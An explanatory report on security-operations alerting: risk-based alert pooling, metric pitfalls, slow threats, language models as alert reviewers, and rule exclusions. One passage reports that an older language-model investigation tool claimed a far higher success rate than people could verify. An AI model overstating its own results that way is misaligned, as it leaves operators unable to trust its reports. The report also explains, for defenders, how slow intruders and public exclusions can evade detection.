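A security team's detection rules produce many alerts that are too weak to investigate one by one. *Risk-based alerting* groups them by computer or user and triggers a review only when the combined alerts look dangerous. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one machine within a day could mean malware is stealing data. Practitioners have promoted the method since 2018 and report large reductions in false alarms. Uetz and colleagues ran what they believe is the first systematic test.

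They collected 12 rules that practitioners use to combine alerts, reduced ten of them to three general ideas, and added two more. Each of the five gives every alert a score between 0 and 1:

- *Severity* depends on how serious the author of the detection rule considered it.
- *Accumulation* rises with the number of alerts from the same machine around that time.
- *Variety* rises with the number of different rules that fired on the same machine around that time.
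- *Rarity* is high for types of alert that seldom occur.
- *Aperiodicity* is high for alerts that occur irregularly, since scheduled jobs cause many false alarms.

The combined method takes a weighted average of the five. To test it fairly, Uetz and colleagues set the weights for each dataset based on the weights that worked best on the other seven.

They measured the rankings by AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) describes it as the average recall over all possible false-alarm rates. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

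| Dataset (tool that raised the alerts) | Length | Share of alerts from attacks | AUROC, severity only | AUROC, combined | AUROC, combined, looking back only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEDALE (Sigma) | 27 days | 3% | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ERPCorp (Falco) | 6 days | 12% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AIT-ADS (Wazuh) | 4 days | 33% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| AIT-ADS (Suricata) | 4 days | 0.5% | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
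| SOCBED (Sigma) | 95 minutes | 21% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| SOCBED (Suricata) | 85 minutes | 81% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| APT29S2 (Sigma) | 19 minutes | 98% | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| APT29S2 (Suricata) | 11 minutes | 31% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Mean | | | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The combined method averaged 0.92, against 0.72 for ranking by severity. Most of that performance came from variety, which reached 0.87 alone. Rarity and aperiodicity did no better than chance overall, partly because a single attack can set off thousands of identical alerts. Only the ERPCorp data come from a real company's network, with a simulated attack added. The method did as well on them as on any other dataset, so the artificial datasets don't seem to have been unusually easy.

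The last column of the table matters for live monitoring. By default, the windows for accumulation and variety cover time before and after each alert, so an alert's score depends partly on what happens after it. With an hour-long window, the team has to wait 30 minutes for the final score. A monitor that must respond at once can use only what came before the alert, and the average for accumulation and variety then falls from 0.79 to 0.70. The first alerts in an attack have no earlier ones to support them.

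Uetz and colleagues consider this drawback manageable, but it removes most of the combined method's advantage over severity, and nearly all of it on the 27-day dataset. A team looking for slow threats can avoid the drawback by rescoring old alerts as new ones arrive, because it loses little by waiting half an hour, or even half a day.

### What the time windows mean for slow threats

Uetz and colleagues tried windows of a minute, an hour and a day. Accumulation worked best with a minute (0.81, against 0.72 for an hour and 0.75 for a day), while variety worked best with an hour (0.87) or a day (0.85). They didn't test longer windows because most of the datasets are too short. They acknowledge that an attacker could wait longer than the window between steps, but point out that a single step often triggers several rules at once.

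They draw no conclusions about attacks that last for months, but their set-up gives several reasons to doubt that the 0.92 would hold for such attacks. The best window depends on how fast the attackers in the test worked. In one of the four-day datasets, nearly all the attack alerts came in two bursts within two minutes, so a short window is bound to do well on it.

Detecting a slow attack requires counting alerts over a much longer period. Suppose a computer produces an average of four harmless alerts a day, arriving at random, and an intruder adds one more each day. Over a single day, the extra alert is half a standard deviation above normal. Over 30 days, the 30 extra alerts, on top of an expected 120, are 2.7 standard deviations above normal, and over 90 days the excess reaches 4.7 standard deviations. Under a strict false-alarm budget, only the 90-day count would stand out, and only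 if the computer's normal rate stayed constant throughout.

Pooling also starts from alerts, so a step that triggers no rule adds nothing to the pool. The employee who copies 40 extra records a day would go undetected unless a rule fired on a change that small.

The base rates are also a problem. Uetz and colleagues left out the Suricata alerts from the 27-day recording because only two of about 130,000 came from the attack, which would have made the results unstable. This was statistically sensible, but it excluded the only set of alerts with a base rate close to Axelsson's 2 in 100,000.

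Some detectors don't need a time window. An early example was designed to catch network scans, in which an attacker tries many addresses to find machines that respond. Detectors of the time typically counted how many addresses a source contacted within a fixed period, so a scanner could escape by slowing down. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes a detector that ignores the time between attempts. A scanner's first connection to a machine usually fails and a legitimate user's usually succeeds, so the detector updates the odds that a source is scanning after every attempt. If 80% of legitimate attempts succeed and 80% of scanning attempts fail, each failure multiplies those odds by four, and four failures in a row multiply them by 256. The detector can therefore catch a scanner that makes one attempt an hour as easily as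 one that makes a hundred a second, provided that it remembers the source.

This works so well because each attempt is strong evidence. Making each step fainter helps an attacker against such a detector, but spacing out the steps doesn't.

Longer memory can also cause more false alarms. In Canale's main method, each suspicious signal raises the risk score of a user or machine from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), where w is the signal's weight, and the score then fades with a half-life of six hours. Twelve harmless signals with a weight of 0.1 are enough to push the score past the alert limit of 0.7 if none of them has faded. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, and he concluded that risk scores should fade quickly.

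However, some of the added false alarms come from the formula, in which signals can only raise the risk score. CuSum subtracts a little each day to allow for normal variation, so a busy but innocent user doesn't drift toward the limit. Canale's result is a good reason not to lengthen this score's memory, but it doesn't show that long memory causes too many false alarms in general.

*DeepChronos* (2026) assumes that related steps may be hours or days apart and keeps a history beyond the period its neural network covers. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 596 alerts at a large internet company and found that most of the attacks were over within four hours, though a few lasted up to a month. This doesn't show that a longer history is unnecessary, because every attack in the sample had set off an alert, and slow attacks are less likely to do so.

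### How AUROC can hide low recall

Uetz and colleagues chose AUROC because security teams differ in how many alerts they can review, and AUROC averages performance over all thresholds without favouring any team. That average is a poor guide for a team that can review few alerts. False-alarm rates below 0.1% cover only a thousandth of the curve's width, so a detector's performance in that range adds at most 0.001 to its AUROC.

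Two hypothetical detectors both have an AUROC of 0.92. Detector A scores harmful events two standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average, as in the worked example with bell curves. Detector B scores 84% of harmful events above every harmless one and can't distinguish the other 16% from harmless events at all.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day from a million events | Recall of detector A | Recall of detector B |
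|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 4% | 84% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 37% | 84% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 76% | 86% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 98% | 92% |

Detector A fails at strict thresholds, but its AUROC doesn't show this because A does slightly better at thresholds that no operator could use. B is far more useful, but its AUROC doesn't show which attacks it misses. If the 16% of attacks it can't distinguish from normal activity are the slow ones, it will miss nearly all of them at any threshold that keeps alerts within the budget.

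Real detectors can do even worse than A does. Canale tested a neural network that recognises malware from the raw bytes of a file. When the harmless files were built with tools absent from its training data, the network had an AUROC of 0.958 but caught no malware at any tested false-alarm rate of 1% or less. It gave 18% of those harmless files a score above 0.999, so no malware could score high enough to be told apart from them.

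Tied scores cause a similar failure. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) includes a test of a language model that looks for AI agent sessions in which an attacker has tampered with the agent's tools. The model caught 73% of the harmful sessions with a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, but only 0.7% when that rate was limited to 5%. It had given so many sessions the same confidence score that any threshold would flag either the whole group or almost nothing.

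Uetz and colleagues also report an average precision of 0.90 for the combined method. This metric gives more weight to the top of the ranking, but it depends on the base rate, and attacks cause more than 10% of the alerts in six of their eight datasets.

The most useful figures assume that analysts review only the top-ranked 10% of alerts. In AIT-ADS (Suricata), the dataset with the smallest share of attack alerts, the combined method placed 43 of the 44 attack alerts in that top 10%, while ranking by severity placed about 29. Analysts would still have to review about 240 alerts a day. In the 27-day dataset, the combined method placed 50 of 51 attack alerts in the top 10%, compared with about eight for severity, and analysts would review only about seven alerts a day. This is a strong result at a workload that a small team could handle, but it comes from one simulated attack and relies on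 time windows that extend both before and after each alert.

In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) recommend judging prioritisation methods only on their top-ranked alerts, up to the number that analysts can handle in a day. Only a small share of the 87 core studies in their survey had evidence from live operations.

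### Results on longer and more complex intrusions

Canale reports recall at a limit of ten false alarms a day. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of the simulated attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Even with a limit of 100 a day, they found only 1%.

Combining evidence from linked users and machines recovered much of the loss. Some attacks left traces in several layers of the company's systems, such as a stolen login on a laptop followed by unusual activity on a server. Canale's detector found 62% of these within the alert budget when it scored each user or machine separately, and 81% when a high score for one could raise the scores of those linked to it. For attacks confined to one layer, the detection rate rose only from 63% to 66%.

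Canale also added bundles of three faint anomalies on the same user or machine, which is the closest his tests come to a slow threat. One method that combines signals found 70% of these bundles. When he limited it to ten false alarms a day, it found 37% of all the attacks in those simulations, and pattern-matching rules found none.

Bulk data theft visible in only one log escaped every method that stayed within the budget. Canale then added a separate baseline for each user, table and hour of the day, and the detector found 29 of the 39 thefts with no extra false alarms. Thefts could not be told apart from nightly backups when the baseline ignored the hour. The improvement supports the earlier conclusion that reducing random variation in a score can catch more harm without more reviews. However, Canale designed the fix after seeing what the detector had missed, so it may do less well on other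 thefts. His complete system found 88% of attacks of the types he had used to tune its rules and 17% of new types.

The results on real logs were much worse. Los Alamos National Laboratory has published 58 days of login records from its network, including the activity of a *red team*, a group that a network's owner allows to attack it as a test. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, Canale's methods found the red team only once. Its logins looked like the millions of times legitimate users logged in to a machine for the first time. On a dataset of detailed activity records from a single computer, one method detected all three labelled attacks about two minutes after they began, but with 109 false alarms a day. No method detected any of the three when limited to ten false alarms a day. Canale didn't test detectors designed for such records, which might have done better.

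Larroche found that published results on the Los Alamos data often look better than this partly because of how researchers prepare the data. One team removed a random selection of users whom the red team had not compromised. Another kept only the compromised users, and a third tested its detector on part of the first 14 days and discarded the remaining 44 days. A defender doesn't know in advance which accounts an attacker has taken over, so removing innocent users eliminates false alarms that would occur in practice. When Larroche retested three well-known detectors on consistently prepared data, the results differed substantially from the published ones.

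The design of these detectors can also make slow intruders harder to catch than fast ones. *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model* (Larroche, 2025) describes a detector that looks for unusual connections between computers and gives extra weight to clusters of them, because intruders usually make several from the same machine. An intruder who makes one connection a week creates no cluster. The detector also compares each connection with all earlier ones and treats any it has seen before as normal. This comparison can therefore come to accept an intruder's repeated connections, just as a baseline can adapt to a theft, although a second comparison, with similar past periods only, may still flag them.

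In *SENTINEL*, Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for attackers who use only the legitimate administration tools built into Windows. It caught 81.8% of malicious commands at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, against 69.7% for a baseline model. The whole dataset has only 6,613 harmless commands, so that rate amounts to about seven false alarms, and a few more or fewer could change the result noticeably. Shoeb and colleagues cite an intrusion that lasted more than 18 months as a reason for their work, but the detector considers at most five commands together, all from the same hour, so it can't connect steps that are days or weeks apart.

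### Language models as alert reviewers

A monitor's first stage can raise more false alarms if something cheaper than a person reviews its output. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), the first stage keeps every labelled attack period in five of six intrusion datasets and 70% of them in the sixth. It also keeps some harmless periods, which a language model then has to dismiss.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how often such a reviewer dismisses real attacks. They used 1,247 alerts from the same simulated four-day scenario as two of Uetz and colleagues' datasets, and 225 of the alerts came from attacks. For each alert, the language model, GPT-4.1 (April 2025), could search the surrounding logs before deciding whether to dismiss the alert or pass it to an analyst.

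The model dismissed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts under each of the five common ways of organising its work that were tested. It missed the fewest with the simplest, which used a few searches and one decision. Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. One form of self-checking corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

Many errors came from treating an empty search as proof that the activity was harmless. One version of the reviewer dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something.

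Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among three agents. One investigates the alert and proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This arrangement missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Each alert took 13 seconds and cost about $0.11.

Newer models can make the same kind of mistake. In November 2026, Canale had Gemini 4 review the alerts from one of his detectors. False alarms fell from about 33 a day to three, but 12 of the 39 attacks the detector had found disappeared from the analysts' queue. With a smaller Gemini model, 17 disappeared.

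Canale got better results by improving the detector and limiting which alerts the model, Gemini 4, could dismiss. The most suspicious alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could dismiss the others only if it stated high confidence. Adding the model cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and the system still found 61% of attacks. In three further simulations, however, the model dismissed four of the 23 attacks whose detection depended on its verdict. Detecting a slow threat would probably also depend on the model, because the threat's risk score would be too low to send it straight to an analyst.

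Whether cheap review enlarges the budget depends on how well it handles such faint cases. Suppose operators lower the million-event monitor's threshold until 1% of harmless events set off an alert, or 10,000 a day. If the three-agent reviewer had the same error rates as in the test, it would pass on about 120 false alarms a day, close to the original budget of 100. It would cost about $1,100 a day, while people spending five minutes on each alert would need more than 800 hours. The monitor would flag 37% of events with a shift of two, and 36% of all such events would reach an analyst, compared with 4% before. Even if the reviewer dismissed 40% of the real attacks it saw, 22% would still reach an analyst.

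That calculation assumes that the reviewer judges faint events as well as obvious ones, which the test gives some reason to doubt. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two noisy kinds of scanning, and the three-agent reviewer missed three of those. It missed four of the other five, which came from rarer steps in the attack. Five alerts are far too few to establish a rate, as Tsegai and colleagues point out. But if the reviewer dismissed 80% of faint attacks, only 7% of events with a shift of two would reach an analyst, and most of the benefit would be lost.

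To catch a slow threat, the reviewer would need information that the monitor didn't use, such as whether the employee had a reason to open each record. If the reviewer has only one day's alert and logs, it will often dismiss the alert for the same reason the monitor gave the event a low score.

An operator also can't rely on a reviewer's own report of its success. At the internet company that Li and colleagues studied, an older language-model tool reported a much higher success rate than the 64.7% that people could verify. The company replaced it with a system that has investigated 53,849 alerts, at less than $0.10 and four minutes each. Staff check ten investigations a day, and more than 96% of the 980 they have checked were successful. These checks cover only the alerts the system receives, so they can't reveal attacks that never set off an alert.

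## What alert queues and rule histories in working security teams show

A working security team's alert queue contains real traffic and real intruders, which most controlled tests lack, but nobody has labelled its contents in advance. To estimate what the queue missed, researchers need a separate record of attacks, including those discovered in other ways. Organisations rarely let outsiders see the queue or the record.

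In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115,617,526 alerts raised between April 2018 and July 2022 by network-monitoring software at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois. They compared these alerts with the security team's reports on the 11 successful attacks it knew of from that period.

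### Alerts and attacks at one research centre

The software raised an average of about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020, and just under 25,000 a day from December 2020, when the rules were less noisy. By then an automatic system handled 45% of alerts, mostly by blocking the address that had caused them, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. Reviewing each of those for five minutes would take more than 1,100 hours a day, so the team can't have examined most of them individually.

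Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Legitimate activity that correctly matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The figures for failed attempts and legitimate activity are minimums, because the researchers counted only clear cases. The unknown alerts could include more of both, along with plain errors and attacks the team never noticed.

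The 0.01% comes from three attacks, one of which caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. In that attack, an intruder got in through a database account that had no password in November 2021. The break-in set off no alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the intruder used the machine to scan 250 outside computers within five seconds. An analyst recognised the attack about three and a half hours after that. The same attacker had scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier, which raised five alerts that nobody acted on. Yang and colleagues note that an intruder who stayed quiet after breaking in could have been hard to detect. Without this attack, only 13 of the 14.4 million alerts would have come from successful attacks, or about one in a million.

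The 11 attacks show how much the alerts depended on noisy behaviour:

| What the intruder did | Alerts from the attack | All alerts that day | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a stolen account, leaked credentials | None relevant | 55,499 | A user |
| Used a stolen account, scanned other machines | 22 | 163,878 | Network alerts |
| Used a stolen account, leaked data | 0 | 82,959 | Other people or tools |
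| Used a stolen account, sent spam | Log missing | 97,545 | Network alerts |
| Exploited an unknown software flaw, scanned | 18 | 124,154 | Network alerts |
| Used a stolen account, connected to outside machines | Log missing | Log missing | Network alerts |
| Used a stolen account, sent phishing emails | 0 | 134,847 | A user |
| Used a stolen account, mined cryptocurrency | 0 | 31,438 | Other people or tools |
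| Used an open port to attack others | 12 | 17,946 | Network alerts |
| Broke into a database, scanned | 1,101 | 17,839 | Network alerts |
| Mined cryptocurrency from an internal account | 1 | 24,921 | Network alerts |

The network alerts could not detect four of the 11 cases. In two of them, the intruder took only a small amount of data, such as credentials and meeting notes. In a third, the intruder sent only a few phishing emails. The fourth was the earlier of the two cryptocurrency mining cases. The team then wrote a rule for that behaviour, and the rule caught the later miner with a single alert on a day with nearly 25,000 other alerts.

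Seven out of 11 is a recall of 64%, but with so few attacks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 85%. That range covers only attacks that someone eventually noticed. If the centre had suffered as many unnoticed attacks as known ones, recall would have been 32%. On the other hand, the figure covers only network alerts, and the team also had alerts from software on individual computers, which Yang and colleagues could not obtain.

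Like slow threats, the four missed attacks did their harm without much unusual traffic, but they don't show that the false-alarm budget caused the misses. The centre's researchers log in from all over the world, so an attacker with a stolen password looks much like a researcher abroad, and a lower threshold might only have flagged more researchers.

The centre also keeps reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002. The team could date both the start and the discovery of 96 of them, and 63 of those were discovered on the day they began. Since a major upgrade of staff and tools in 2010 and 2011, almost all of the attacks with both dates have been discovered the same day. Before then, some attacks lasted more than 300 days, for reasons that included intruders who scanned the network extremely slowly, malware that lay dormant, and floods of traffic that distracted the team from the real break-in.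 The other 131 reports lack at least one of the two dates, and the start of an attack is probably hardest to establish when it was long ago.

Yang and colleagues warn against generalising from one site. The centre keeps part of its network open to outside researchers, so it sees far more scanning than a company behind a strict firewall would. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at nearly 1,000. Part of the gap may exist because some teams count every alert and others count only those that reach an analyst.

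### What counts as a false alarm

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, asked security staff what they meant by a false alarm. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres, the teams that monitor companies' networks. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise alarms when nothing has happened, and two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools frequently miss attacks, six disagreed and nine chose the neutral answer. That uncertainty is understandable, because staff deal with false alarms every day but learn of a missed attack only if something else reveals it.

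The 99% in the title comes from one interviewee, who added, "but we still have to look at them." Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most such alarms are *benign triggers*, in which the activity matches the rule exactly but has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java works as intended when it flags one that a company has knowingly kept for an old system. In a false alarm in the narrow sense, the tool is mistaken and the activity it reports did not occur.

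Some cases fall in between. One interviewee had a customer that sells a product called a "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting data. Every sale set off an alarm for database attacks. The rule matched the words its author specified, but those words are poor evidence of an attack.

An analyst needs to know the organisation to recognise a benign trigger. After a lack of traffic on a Friday proved to be normal, one interviewee learned to check which days customers worked. Another team investigated a surge of unusual traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. At the research centre, the most persistent "attacker" in the records, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the centre's own security team had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented.

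Alahmadi and colleagues found their interviewees through institutional contacts, and five of the seven centres were in the UK, so the interviews show that staff make this distinction but not how common benign triggers are. The counts from Yang and colleagues help with that. Depending on the definition, the same 14.4 million alerts are almost all false or mostly correct:

| Alerts counted as false | Share of alerts | Alerts a day |
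|---|---|---|
| All except those from successful attacks | 99.99% | 24,963 |
| All except those from successful or failed attacks | 73% | 18,131 |
| At most the unexplained ones | 24% | 5,922 |

This report counts any alert on harmless activity as a false alarm, which includes benign triggers but not failed attacks. By that definition, between 49% and 73% of the alerts were false alarms, depending on how many of the unexplained alerts were harmless.

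The 49% includes about 2.5 million notices of logging failures, which Yang and colleagues count as benign triggers even though a logging failure isn't legitimate activity that resembles an attack. Without those notices, benign triggers would make up about 31% of all alerts. Another 2.7 million benign triggers came from outside security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences, mostly for a single software flaw in early 2022. The share might be quite different in a year without such a flaw.

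The same problem arises with newer systems. *ADR* (2026) describes a tool that monitors AI agents inside a company. Reviewers judged 34% of its alerts true, 17% true but not malicious, and 49% false. Most of the middle group came from the company's own security testers. The false-alarm share is 49% or 66%, depending on whether that group counts as false alarms. GUIDE, Microsoft's public dataset of one million security incidents, avoids this ambiguity by grading true positives, benign positives and false positives separately, according to *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024). *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) reports that the incidents come from about 6,100 organisations, which makes GUIDE far less dependent on one site than the research centre's data. However, its grades cover only incidents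 that a detector had already found.

For a false-alarm budget, the time an alert takes matters more than whether it was a benign trigger or a tool's mistake. A benign trigger takes an analyst at least as long as a mistake, and often longer, because the analyst has to find out whether someone had a good reason for the activity. The distinction matters more when a team tries to reduce the load, because better software can remove mistakes but needs information about the organisation to remove benign triggers.

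A slow thief is also hardest to find among benign triggers. An employee who copies records to sell them sets off the same rule as one who copies them for work, so analysts who have learned to expect an innocent explanation for such alerts are more likely to overlook the thief.

### How detection rules collect exclusions

When the same harmless event keeps triggering alerts, security teams usually change the rule. A *detection rule* is a standing query that security software runs against every new log record, and an *exclusion* is a condition under which the rule doesn't alert. One public rule alerts on the deletion of scheduled tasks that help protect a Windows computer. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus program remove such tasks and put them back, so every upgrade raised an alert. A maintainer added an exclusion by changing the rule's condition from "selection" to "selection and not filter",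 where the filter covers the circumstances of the upgrade.

Companies seldom publish their rules, because that would reveal what they can and can't detect. The main exception is Sigma, a public collection of rules that practitioners from many organisations maintain and many security products use. Its rules check each log record separately, without counting or storing earlier ones, so they have the same weakness as the memoryless monitor. Adding an exclusion makes them match even fewer records. Sigma had no way to link several events until August 2024.

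Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced the histories of 6,859 rules from Sigma and a similar collection run by the software company Splunk. Maintainers had changed the detection logic of about 56% of them. Between a quarter and a third of rules alternated between catching more and raising fewer false alarms, without settling. When a Sigma revision exactly undid the previous revision's structural changes, the median time between the two was 114.5 hours, or less than five days. This median covers only changes that were undone, so it doesn't show that maintainers generally correct rules promptly.

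Dhananjeyan and Kumaran set out to follow those changes. They took nine years of Sigma's history, which contains 8,234 revisions to the detection logic of 2,355 rules, and applied a fixed test to each revision:

1. List the conditions in the old and new versions, and separate those that select records from those that exclude them.
2. Check whether the exclusions have grown, either through a new condition or through a new value in an existing list.
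3. Check that the number of selecting conditions has not grown.

A revision that passes both checks counts as a narrowing. The third step is needed because maintainers sometimes extend a rule to a new kind of event and add an exclusion to make the extension usable. The revised rule catches more than before, but without this step the test would count it as narrower.

Counting values as well as conditions made a large difference, because in 503 cases, or 31% of all narrowings, the maintainer had only added an entry to an existing list. Such an addition leaves the rule's structure unchanged, so a method that compares structures, like Long and Evans's, can't detect it.

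To check the test, one author judged 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' explanations. Of the 58 flagged revisions that the author could classify, 48 were real narrowings, a precision of 0.828. Estimated recall was 0.911. The author could not classify 27 of the 120 from the text, which shows how hard it is to tell narrowing from rewriting without knowing where a rule runs.

The recall figure is much less certain than it looks because it rests on only 35 unflagged revisions that the author could classify. Of these, 13 came from the 5,861 revisions in which the test found no change to the exclusions, and none of the 13 was a narrowing. But a sample of 13 with no misses is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 20%. At that rate, the test would have overlooked about 1,200 narrowings and its recall would be close to 50%. Missed narrowings would make the study's count too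 low.

The maintainers' notes provide some independent support. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran matched about three-quarters of the narrowings to a single note. They found terms such as "false positive" or "noisy" in 31% of those notes, compared with 3% of notes for revisions that neither added nor removed exclusions.

Over the nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. If only 83% of the additions are real and all the removals are real, the ratio is still about 4.5 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended with more exclusions than they started with and 37 ended with fewer. Rules averaged less than 0.1 exclusions in the early years and about 0.57 by 2026.

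Rules vary widely around these averages. Only about one in five has any exclusions, while a few have dozens. Most exclusions come after the first weeks of tuning, since the median rule was 492 days old when it gained one.

### How long exclusions last

Measuring how long exclusions last is harder than counting them. Some were only months old when the records ended in April 2026, so nobody can yet know whether they will last three years. Averaging only the exclusions that maintainers have removed would repeat the problem with the 114.5 hours, because it would leave out all the durable ones.

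Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each short interval of time, it calculates the share of exclusions under observation at the start that survive to the end. It then multiplies these shares together. A recent exclusion counts for as long as it has been observed, then drops out of the calculation without counting as removed or permanent.

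By this estimate, 96.6% of exclusions last at least a month, 89.9% at least a year and 86.7% at least three years. An exclusion that has lasted a year therefore has about a 96% chance of lasting another two. The method assumes that maintainers will remove recent exclusions at about the same rate as older ones. Of the 1,584 exclusions that could be followed, 1,381 were still in force when the records ended.

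The true figure is probably higher still. The study counts an exclusion as removed when the total number in its rule falls back to the earlier level, even if the maintainer removed a different one. It also counts some exclusions as removed when they were only rewritten. For example, one rule, which looks for behaviour common to backup software and ransomware, collected 27 exclusions. Three of these count as removed, but maintainers had only rewritten them in a slightly different form.

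Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that teams remove so few exclusions because people usually review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would prompt a review. This would explain why three-quarters of removals happen within a year, while someone still remembers why the exclusion was added. The study did not test this explanation directly.

They also asked whether maintainers take more care where an exclusion matters most. Sigma's rules carry labels from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and about a quarter of the techniques that appear have only one rule. If an exclusion lets an intruder past that rule, no other rule in the collection covers that technique. Yet 63 of the 71 exclusions on such rules (89%) were still in force, compared with 86% of the 1,268 exclusions on rules that overlap with others. If overlap made no difference, chance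 alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

This is good evidence against a strong tendency to protect the only rule for a technique, but 71 exclusions are too few to rule out a moderate one. Maintainers removed 11% of them (uncertainty range about 6% to 21%), compared with 14% in the other group. The labels are also imperfect, because rule authors assign them and nobody checks them systematically.

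### Whether the exclusions are justified

Each exclusion may be sensible, because a maintainer with a noisy rule has few alternatives. Removing the harmless software is usually someone else's decision, and the log may not contain the information a more precise rule would need to separate harmless activity from malicious activity. Lowering the alert's priority leaves just as many alerts. Deleting the rule gives up all of its coverage, while an exclusion gives up only a small part. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran object only that nobody revisits the accumulated exclusions as a whole.

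If half of the million-event monitor's 100 daily false alarms come from one backup program, the operator can exclude that program and lower the threshold from 3.72 to 3.54 while still getting 100 false alarms a day. For harmful events with a shift of four, recall rises from 61% to 68% outside the exclusion and falls to zero inside it. The monitor therefore catches more harmful events overall as long as fewer than about a tenth of them fall inside the exclusion.

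An accidental fault, or an intruder who does not know about an exclusion, will often cause some harm outside it, but an intruder who knows about it can keep all the harm inside. Sigma's exclusions are public, and many depend on attributes that an intruder can influence. Others describe circumstances that an intruder could create only after gaining extra privileges, and these weaken detection much less. The value of an exclusion therefore depends on the conditions it uses as well as on how many false alarms it removes.

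A narrow exclusion may also be better than letting analysts get used to ignoring an alert. If they see the same harmless alert every day, they will start to dismiss it without looking, and they may do the same with alerts that only look similar. An exclusion at least leaves a written record that someone can examine later, including in the scheduled reviews that several teams recommend.

Sigma's history is limited evidence about working systems because Sigma is a public collection. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran didn't observe any company's network or any attacker, so they can't say whether an intruder has ever used one of these gaps. A company may remove an inherited exclusion, add dozens of its own, or run another tool that covers the same technique. The maintainer of the rule with 27 exclusions left a comment asking users to replace a broad exclusion with the specific applications they run. The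 public version has kept that exclusion for three and a half years, but Dhananjeyan and Kumaran can't tell how many users replaced it.

Companies may also face different pressures than volunteers do. Their analysts have to deal with the false alarms themselves, which gives them more reason to add exclusions, but they know their own network and can judge better when an exclusion is out of date. Long and Evans caution that public collections can't be used to measure directly how much tuning companies do. Teams also widen their coverage, as the research centre did with its new rule against cryptocurrency mining. They typically do this after an attack has exposed a gap, so a slow threat that nobody discovers doesn't prompt a correction.

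### How long intruders stay undetected

The most widely quoted measure of what security teams miss is *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone detects it. The newest large collection of dwell times is in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Mandiant, a Google company, investigates intrusions for other organisations and spent more than 500,000 hours doing so in 2025. The median dwell time that year was 14 days. SecurityWeek reports medians of 146 days for 2015, 10 for 2023 and 11 for 2024, so the recent rise is small compared with the earlier fall.

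The median varies widely by type of intruder. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who hide their identity to work in companies' IT departments. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy piece of malware, lasted 393 days on average. Spies and hidden employees have more reason to be patient than most criminals, who want money quickly.

Some criminals end the dwell time themselves by telling the victim about the intrusion. Attackers were the first to do so in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, usually because they wanted to be paid. Across all of Mandiant's cases, the organisation found the intrusion itself in 52%, an outsider reported it in 34%, and the attacker announced it in 14%. Dwell time can therefore be short because the attacker finished early, even when no monitor caught the intrusion.

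A more serious problem is that these statistics omit every intrusion that nobody has found. Suppose 100 intruders enter various networks. Security teams find 50 of them after ten days and ten after 200 days, and they never find the other 40. The median dwell time of the 60 known cases is ten days, and the average is 42. If the teams had missed the ten slow cases as well, the median would still be ten days and the average would fall to ten, so worse detection would produce a better average.

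Dwell times can also rise because a team has started finding old intrusions. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases it handled. The figures don't show whether it handled that many because more such intruders are active, because organisations have become better at finding them, or because more victims have called Mandiant.

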